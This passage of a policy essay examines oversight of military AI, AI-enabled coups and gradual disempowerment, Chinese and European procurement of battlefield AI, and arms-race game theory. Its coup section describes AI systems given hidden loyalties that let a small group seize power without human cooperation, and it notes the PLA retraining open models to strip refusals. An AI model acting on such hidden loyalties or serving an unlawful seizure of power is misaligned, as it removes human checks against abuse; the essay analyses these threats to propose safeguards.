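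British committees can investigate well, but they have less power than Congress to compel the government to act. Congress can put a deadline or a ban into an annual defence act, sometimes against the administration's wishes. Parliament has no equivalent act of detailed instructions, and it approves defence spending in large blocks that it almost never changes. A government with a majority can usually reject a committee's advice. Secrecy hampers oversight in both countries. The committee that oversees British intelligence agencies can see classified material, but the Defence Committee has no general right to do so.

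### The case that rules slow useful systems

Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Senate appropriators have also complained about the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys new technology. The president's June memorandum ordered a review to get the newest models from several suppliers into use quickly.

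Oversight can delay fixes, and those delays can lead to deaths. If the law required 15 days' notice before every update, a unit whose vision model kept missing missile launchers in snow would have to wait that long for a tested fix. Writing reports also takes officials' time, and the people who understand a system best are usually the ones trying to fix it. Small suppliers may give up if they have to hire another lawyer for each new rule.

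Statutory rules can also become outdated. A law requiring an operator to confirm every detection would have seemed reasonable in 2017, but the NGA's models now produce millions of detections a day. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons could expire after a year or two, so that Congress has to revisit them.

These are good arguments against requiring approval for every change, but they are much weaker against keeping logs, reporting waivers afterwards or naming the person responsible for a system, because none of these has to delay its use. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act sensibly requires the Pentagon, when it sets security rules for AI contractors, to weigh how much the rules would slow development against how much they would reduce risks to national security. The quality of that comparison will depend on whether officials measure both effects, and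 Hegseth reached a conclusion in his memo before they had done so.

The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) argues for stronger protections in the 2027 act. Congress could limit the delay from advance approval by requiring it only for large changes to lethal or surveillance systems. Routine updates could go ahead with a record that auditors can check later.

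### Whether embedded AI could concentrate power

Most oversight depends on an unlawful order having to pass through many people, any of whom might refuse or report it. Two works from 2025 argue that AI could remove this protection. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a small group that seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process that could happen without anyone planning it.

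Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that leaders who want to seize or keep power illegally have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work, a leader would need only the few people who control the systems. The systems might be openly loyal to the head of government, or someone might have given them a hidden loyalty. A small group could also have sole access to AI much better than everyone else's.

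The more people a plan needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse and expose it. Suppose a plan needs 500 people, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of doing so. The chance that everyone cooperates is about 0.7 percent (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). If AI reduces the number to 20, the chance rises to about 82 percent (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). In reality, people influence one another and a leader would choose loyal ones, so a large group may be less of a safeguard than this calculation suggests. But it would also be easier to choose only loyalists if the plan needed just 20 people.

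Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaces more of this work, governments have less reason to respond to the public, even if every step looks like an ordinary gain in efficiency. In a defence ministry, officials might automate one planning office at a time and eventually remove the staff who used to object, without ever deciding to do so.

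Procurement could reduce both risks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no one person directs enough of it to carry out a coup. They also want governments to require independent checks for hidden loyalties, rules against helping with a coup, and more technical expertise in the legislature. Buying several models would not prevent one office from controlling them all if it could instruct every model through a shared platform. The force would also have to divide administrator rights and keep logs that administrators could not erase.

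Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, a supplier that decides on its own to train a model to refuse unlawful orders may count as manipulating the product. The Pentagon or Congress could avoid this problem by making the refusals a requirement. Someone would still have to decide which orders the model should treat as unlawful, and a mistake could lead it to refuse orders needed for a legitimate defence.

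One objection is that military institutions change too slowly for a small group to automate them unnoticed. The armed services have separate networks, budgets and commanders, and people still maintain aircraft, load weapons and guard bases. MSS currently spreads work among many people. These conditions make an AI-enabled coup with today's systems very unlikely, but they are less reassuring about the future because senior officials have pushed the whole force onto one platform.

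Existing law is another protection. American officers swear to support the Constitution, troops must disobey clearly unlawful orders, and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the armed forces to enforce domestic law. These rules still bind anyone who directs an AI system. But a court can punish that person only after the crime, and may be unable to if a coup succeeds. An AI agent has sworn no oath and has no career to lose, so the rules would do less to prevent a crime if agents carried out most of the tasks involved.

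A further objection is that some concentration of power is legitimate. Voters elect a president to command the armed forces, and officers who block lawful orders weaken democracy. The remedies therefore need to distinguish unlawful orders from unpopular ones. Kulveit and colleagues may also understate how far people can keep political power without being economically useful. Pensioners no longer work, but they vote, and governments give them close attention. Their influence depends on working elections and courts, which a deliberate seizure of power would threaten.

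The risk seems most immediate in surveillance. Software can replace few soldiers today, but an LLM could already do much of the work of profiling people. Profiling a million people by hand in a year would take about 1,000 analysts, any of whom might tell a journalist or a member of Congress. With AI, a small team could do the same work. The 2027 act's limits on domestic surveillance may therefore matter more to this argument than its rules on autonomous weapons.

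## Competition and dependence between states

Governments accept many of the risks of embedded AI because they expect it to help them against rivals. A state that can't build such systems can buy them from an ally, but then depends on a foreign company and on that company's government.

### Where an advantage could come from

The best-supported benefits are faster decisions and smaller staffs. The gains reported from exercises with MSS are so large that some of the improvement would probably remain in a war.

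The value of speed depends on what the opponent does. Suppose a missile launcher stays in each place for 15 minutes, and a drone spots it at a random moment in that period. A force that needs 20 minutes to strike will always miss, one that needs 10 will hit it a third of the time, and one that needs 5 will hit it two-thirds of the time. But if the launcher's crew learns to move every 5 minutes, all three forces will miss.

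The evidence that AI helps a force use its stocks better is weaker, because it comes mostly from suppliers and from peacetime. The effect could still be large, since a state that runs out of interceptors before its opponent may have to stop fighting, however fast its targeting is.

Combat data may give an advantage that grows over time. By the end of 2024, one Ukrainian system had collected about two million hours of drone video. Developers can use such video to train models to recognise a tank under camouflage netting, and the improved models then help to collect more. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it must rely more on exercises and simulations. This argument is plausible, but there is little public evidence of how much the extra footage improved results in battle. The data also lose value when the enemy or the terrain changes, so video of Russian armour in Ukrainian fields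 would be little help in finding ships near Taiwan.

### China's purchases

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its contract notices, so outsiders can see part of what it buys. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published two large studies of notices from January 2023 to December 2024.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 Chinese contract award notices. They used keywords and LLMs to identify AI-related contracts, extracted the winners and prices with LLMs, and checked some of the results by hand. The AI-related category was broad and included drones, data systems and virtual reality. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. This total is less than half the ceiling of the Pentagon's main MSS contract,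 but it excludes classified contracts, so the comparison shows little about total spending.

State-owned companies won the largest contracts, averaging about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for companies that reported no state ownership. Companies in the second group won more contracts, however, and made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two. Most of these repeat winners without state ownership were founded after 2010. The most successful was iFlytek Digital, a speech-technology company that won 20 contracts, including one for a decision-support system. China's use of young private suppliers isn't new. An earlier CSET study identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA and found that most were young private companies.

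McFaul and colleagues also found that each type of supplier won just over 60 percent of the contracts it was known to have bid for. They take this as a sign that state-owned firms face real competition. The evidence is fairly weak, because the notices name only the three most competitive bidders and the analysis leaves out organisations that won fewer than two contracts, including any private firm that bid often and always lost.

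In the second study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests for proposals and read a large subset. Many were for systems that resemble parts of MSS. One was for a system to automatically match intelligence from several sources by target location, and another was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA also wanted software to predict political events from news and social media, and tools to find American ships and submarines. Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was running many cheap experiments and expected some to fail.

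Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want decision-support software partly because its leaders distrust their officers' judgement. If so, automation bias could be a particular problem in China, since an officer will find it hard to overrule software that his superiors trust more than they trust him.

#### DeepSeek and other commercial models

The PLA has asked for specific commercial LLMs since at least October 2024, when a notice called for models from the Chinese developer Zhipu, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). In 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that makes open-weight LLMs, became a popular choice. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found that dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period called for tools built on its models. Private companies won most of these contracts. A Reuters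 review carried by The Jerusalem Post found a dozen PLA tenders that indicated DeepSeek use and only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Some notices name several suppliers. IANS reported that one from May 2026 required models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to run on an internal military network with no internet connection. A July notice specified DeepSeek for a cyberattack training facility. IANS took these records from a report by two US House committees, whose Republican chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese models. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

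Running an open-weight model on its own network gives the PLA much of the control that the Pentagon lacked with Claude. DeepSeek can't see the prompts or withdraw a model that the PLA has already copied, and military engineers can retrain it to remove refusals. The PLA could also replace one of the four models with another at fairly short notice.

China still depends on other countries for some of the inputs to its military AI. Reuters found 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, which the United States stopped exporting to China in 2022, and 15 from the same institutions that mentioned Huawei's substitute. Some of the A100s may have arrived before the ban. Chinese researchers have also trained military models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train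 defence systems* (2026) describes one case in which a PLA cyber and intelligence unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run inside military networks, where OpenAI could neither monitor it nor switch it off.

#### What tenders cannot show

A tender shows that somebody in the PLA wanted a product and was allowed to request it, and an award shows that a company promised to supply it. Neither shows that the product worked, that soldiers use it or that a commander trusts it. Probasco and colleagues say this about their own data. Reuters also could not establish whether companies had built all the products in the records it reviewed.

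Chinese performance claims have the same weakness as American ones. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system based on DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify the claim, and the reported result doesn't show whether the assessments were good.

Other Chinese researchers are more sceptical. Cheung and Lau cite military papers reporting that a smaller DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and that some tests used samples too small to support firm conclusions. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which reviewed 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022, found that many experts feared the PLA was behind the US military in fielding AI. Those articles are now old, and the experts may have stressed the gap to get more funding.

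The records can also understate Chinese capability, because the most advanced systems are probably classified and their contracts would not be published. Better evidence of fielded capability would include repeat orders, maintenance contracts, training courses for ordinary units and footage of exercises. A repeat order suggests that the buyer found the software useful, although the Pentagon's experience shows that buyers also renew because leaving a supplier is expensive.

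### What smaller powers can choose

Few states can afford to build an equivalent of MSS. Much of the cost is the same however many people use the platform. If, hypothetically, development and upkeep cost $200 million a year, a force with 100,000 users would pay $2,000 per user, and a force with 2,000 users would pay $100,000 per user. A small state can buy from an ally, share the cost with its neighbours or manage with simpler software.

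Each choice affects who holds the data, who can update the system and who can cut it off. When Europeans made these choices, they had a recent example of a cut-off. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week during a dispute over peace talks. Ukraine kept its computers and software but lost some of the information that made them useful.

| Buyer | Who holds the data | Who can update or cut off the system | Cost of the alternative |
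|---|---|---|---|
| NATO commands (MSS NATO) | NATO, which receives what members choose to share | Palantir supplies updates and denies that it or Washington can switch the system off | No European platform matches its scale |
| United Kingdom (Palantir) | The defence ministry, according to ministers | Palantir supplies updates and could decline to renew | New data connections and retraining |
| Germany (no Palantir in its armed forces) | The armed forces | Depends on the supplier they choose | Less experience with large operations |
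| Switzerland (no Palantir in its army) | The army | The army and its other suppliers | Fewer ready-made functions |
| France (Artemis.IA) | The armed forces ministry | French companies under French law | Long development, partly on American hardware |
| Ukraine (Delta) | The defence ministry, partly on servers abroad | Ukrainian developers, though foreign companies supply some connections | Years of work by a large technical community |

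#### NATO

On 25 March 2025, two weeks after the pause in intelligence sharing ended, NATO's communications agency (NCIA) and Palantir completed a deal for a NATO version of MSS. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) says the system is for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The defence publication Janes reported that the agency bought it without competition in six months, one of the fastest purchases in NATO's history. A NATO representative defended the choice by saying nine member states already used Maven. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) notes that NATO did not disclose the price, so outsiders can't judge whether it paid more to buy quickly.

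*Palantir versichert Europa* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Palantir said neither it nor the US government could switch off NATO's system. This could well be true, since software on a customer's own computers can keep running without its maker. But Palantir could stop sending updates or refuse to renew the licence, and the United States could stop supplying intelligence. The system would then become less useful over months. NATO could test the claim by disconnecting a copy from Palantir for several weeks and checking whether NATO's engineers could keep it working and fix a serious fault.

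NATO staff are also still learning what to use the system for. Vice Admiral Morley, quoted by Janes, said they were "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" and urged care over the data that goes into and comes out of it. This is a good time to negotiate export rights, before it becomes harder for NATO to switch systems.

#### The United Kingdom

Britain has gone furthest among the large European powers in relying on Palantir. Its defence ministry signed a £75 million agreement with the company in 2022. In September 2025 the two announced a strategic partnership that, according to heise online, covers decision-making and targeting. heise online describes the partnership as worth up to £1.5 billion, but that figure refers to what Palantir said it might invest in Britain. The ministry separately identified possible work worth up to £750 million over five years. At the end of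 2025 it awarded Palantir a three-year contract worth about £240 million without competition.

British ministers have said that the ministry keeps control of its data. This only partly protects Britain, since it doesn't give the country the skill or legal right to run Palantir's software without the company. The promised investment could also make a future government reluctant to switch suppliers, because doing so would put jobs at risk. In return, Britain gets mature software and an easier connection to American forces, alongside which it often fights. That is probably worth more to Britain than to a state that expects to fight only on its own territory.

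#### Germany and Switzerland

Seyfferth reports that the German armed forces do without Palantir's software despite the company's assurances. Germans have argued about the company for years because several state police forces use its products. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down two states' rules allowing police to analyse large amounts of personal data automatically. The ruling made any contract with Palantir more controversial, but it concerned privacy and policing, so it didn't prevent the armed forces from buying a battlefield platform.

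Germany's refusal is also partial. German officers serve at NATO's headquarters in Brunssum in the Netherlands, where Janes reports that MSS NATO is installed. Germany therefore gets some benefit from a platform that its own forces have declined, and partly depends on it.

In an internal report from December 2024, which the Swiss magazine Republik later obtained, Swiss army staff concluded that they could not rule out American authorities gaining access to data in Palantir's systems. The CLOUD Act, an American law from 2018, lets US authorities demand data that an American company controls, even if the data are in another country. The staff also worried about needing Palantir's specialists on site, and recommended looking at alternatives. If the army held all the data on isolated computers, Palantir might have nothing to hand over. But specialists who repair the software may need to see some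 of the data, so relying on them could also expose it to American authorities.

Switzerland could refuse more easily because it is neutral and has little need to share a live map with American commanders. Poland, which chose to buy MSS, would have had more to lose by refusing because its forces expect to fight beside Americans.

#### France

France has tried to develop its own suppliers. The French technology companies Thales and Atos built Artemis.IA, a platform that lets the armed forces search and combine large amounts of data. The defence ministry has also signed a framework agreement with the French LLM developer Mistral. If one of these suppliers refused a military request, France could apply its own laws and would not have to persuade the US government.

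Even so, France is not fully independent. Its domestic intelligence agency began using Palantir after the 2015 Paris attacks and renewed the contract for three years in December 2025, apparently because it still had no adequate replacement. In 2024 the armed forces ministry chose the French company Orange and the American company HPE to build its classified AI supercomputer. The machine would keep running under an American embargo, but repairs and replacement chips could become hard to get. A domestic supplier can also lock in its customer, and France has fewer rival platforms than the United States.

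#### Ukraine

Ukraine's Delta is a live battlefield map that volunteers and soldiers began developing before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The defence ministry now owns it. Delta's developers can change the software without waiting for a foreign company, and they get complaints directly from units at the front. In 2023 the government allowed parts of Delta to run on cloud servers abroad, out of range of Russian missiles, but this made Ukraine depend on foreign hosts. Front-line units often connect through Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX.

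Ukraine can offer its battlefield data in return. In January 2026 it opened a secure environment, built with Palantir, where developers can train models on this data, and in March it offered similar access to allies. Keeping the data in one controlled place lets Ukraine decide who uses it. But a company can keep selling a model for years after training it there, so Ukraine needs to negotiate a share of the benefits before it grants access.

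Ukraine's Delta is the best evidence that a state can build a useful platform without a giant supplier. Other small states may not be able to copy it, because Ukraine had thousands of motivated programmers and wartime use that exposed the platform's faults. Both would be hard for a country at peace to reproduce.

#### The search for a European platform

More governments now want an alternative to Palantir. *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that European defence ministries were trying to limit their dependence on American technology. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, accused European officials of recklessness for turning away from the company (Oren, 2026, *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*). Karp has an obvious commercial interest, but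 some officials agree with part of his argument, saying that Europe has no exact equivalent with Palantir's scale and operational experience (The Jerusalem Post, *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*).

A European platform would need customers before it could gain that experience. In the invented example, ten countries with 2,000 users each could share the $200 million cost and pay $10,000 per user instead of $100,000. But they would have to agree on requirements, and each would want work for its own companies. A cheaper first step would be to agree on common data formats, so that a Swiss, French or Ukrainian system could exchange a target's position with MSS without copying MSS's whole design.

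US lawmakers worry about the same kind of dependence on China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee compare Chinese open-weight models to Huawei equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is fair for products that are hard to trace or remove. But a customer who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if relations with China collapse, so the main risks are hidden behaviour in the model and losing access to newer versions.

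### Does competition force states to test less?

Leaders often defend fast adoption by pointing to a rival, arguing that if China fields a targeting system in six months, the United States can't spend two years testing its own. Probasco and colleagues argue more carefully that China's short deadlines should encourage the Pentagon to reform its purchasing. But many of those deadlines were for small experiments, and nobody outside China knows how many succeeded.

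A simple game shows when this pressure leads to a race. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to test a new system fully or field it early. If only one fields early, it gains a military lead worth 5 points and the other loses 5. Any state that fields early also loses 3 points through failures of the under-tested system, such as missed targets and strikes on its own troops. The values are invented, and each cell lists A's result first.

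| | B tests fully | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| **A fields early** | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

State A does better by fielding early whether state B tests fully (2 instead of 0) or also fields early (−3 instead of −5). The same is true for B, so both field early and get −3, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if they both tested fully.

The race depends on the assumption that the lead benefits a state more than failures harm it. If failures take away 6 points instead of 3, a state that fields early alone gets −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get by testing. If its rival has already fielded early, following would give it −6, compared with −5 for testing. Each state should then test, whether or not its rival fields early.

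Unreliability also makes the lead less valuable. If an early system gives its owner the advantage only half the time, the lead is worth 2.5 points on average. That is less than the 3 points lost to failures, so states no longer have a reason to race. A race therefore requires systems that are unreliable enough to be dangerous but still work often enough for the lead to outweigh the losses.

The argument may fit some AI systems quite well, so it deserves to be taken seriously. A vision model that misses a tenth of launchers could be far better than a few tired analysts who can watch only 15 percent of the video. In that case, waiting a year for a better model puts the military at a real disadvantage. A serious error by a system that drafts strike orders on its own is much more harmful, so the same reasoning would favour waiting.

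States act on what they believe about these values. Secrecy makes it hard to know how good a rival's system is, and officials seeking funding have a reason to overestimate it. American officials cite Chinese progress, while the Chinese experts in CSET's review worried about American progress. If both sides believe the lead is worth 5 when it is worth 2, they will race for an advantage too small to justify racing. Better public evidence about fielded systems could make this mistake less likely, though it could also show that a rival is ahead.

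The people who decide may also not bear the harm. An unreliable system that hits its owner's troops causes trouble at home, but if it hits a school abroad, as US forces did in Minab, most of the harm falls on foreigners. If the total harm is 6 points but the government counts only 3, it will behave as in the first table, even though counting all 6 would favour testing. The fact that unsafe systems harm their owners therefore only partly answers the arms-race argument.

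States can sometimes move quickly and still test their systems. According to heise online, Cameron Stanley of the CDAO has said he aims first for about 80 percent success, then lets soldiers try a system and give "very aggressive" feedback. This is a sensible way to find faults quickly in an exercise, but during a war a targeting tool with the same success rate could produce 200 errors in 1,000 recommendations. A state can resist much of the pressure to take that risk by preparing its test data, networks and testers in advance, so that a full test takes weeks instead of a year.

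### Supply controls and international commitments

States can influence the race by restricting a rival's supplies. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) uses the PLA's requests to argue for tighter limits on advanced chips. The requests show that the PLA wants American hardware, but the effect of the controls is less certain. A Chinese colonel who leads a military research centre told Reuters that US restrictions had affected its AI work "to some degree". Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in looser controls, says that China already has more than enough chips for its military. Both could be right, since running a small model on a drone takes far fewer chips than training a leading LLM. Chip controls also do little to stop distillation.

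Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check, when they acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether its use would be unlawful. Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland are parties. The United States isn't, but the Pentagon reviews the legality of its weapons under its own rules. It is less clear whether the duty covers a platform that ranks targets for a person to approve, or whether a major update requires a new review. States could settle both questions in their own purchasing rules without waiting for a treaty.

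Newer commitments on military AI are voluntary. A political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 calls for testing throughout a system's life and for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China has not. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, which asked states for their views and set no testing standard. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed non-binding principles. The United States and China, the two states whose competition matters most, did not endorse them.

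Even if states agreed to limit military AI, compliance would be difficult to verify. Unlike missiles, software gives inspectors little to count, and a state could show them a well-tested version and install another the next day. Examining the real system might also show a rival how to deceive it.

The speed of detection affects whether a promise can hold. Suppose the two states in the first table face the same choice every six months, and each tests fully until it catches the other fielding early, after which both field early for good. Let d be the weight a state gives to each period compared with the one before, so that d = 0.9 means it values the next period 90 percent as much as the current one. A state that cheats gains 2 points a period until its rival notices, then loses 3 points a period. If it takes k periods to notice, honesty is the better choice when:

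5dᵏ ≥ 2

d has to be at least 0.4 if the rival notices after one period, and at least about 0.8 if it takes four periods, or two years. When detection is slow, agreements therefore work only between governments that care a lot about the future, and a government that feels close to war may not.

States could begin with steps that are easier to check, such as publishing how their testing offices work, exchanging test methods that use no secret data, and quickly telling each other about accidents that might look like attacks. Probasco and colleagues think that binding commitments between the United States and China are unlikely, but that talks about decision-support systems could eventually produce minimum technical standards. The two governments were preparing for talks on AI governance and safety in August 2026, according to AsiaOne, although accusations of distillation had already raised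 tensions.

Verification is much easier between allies because they can write it into their contracts. The NATO members that use Maven could require Palantir to notify all of them of each major update and let them share their test results. If Polish testers found that a new vision model missed launchers in snow, British and American units could keep the old version until Palantir fixed the new one.
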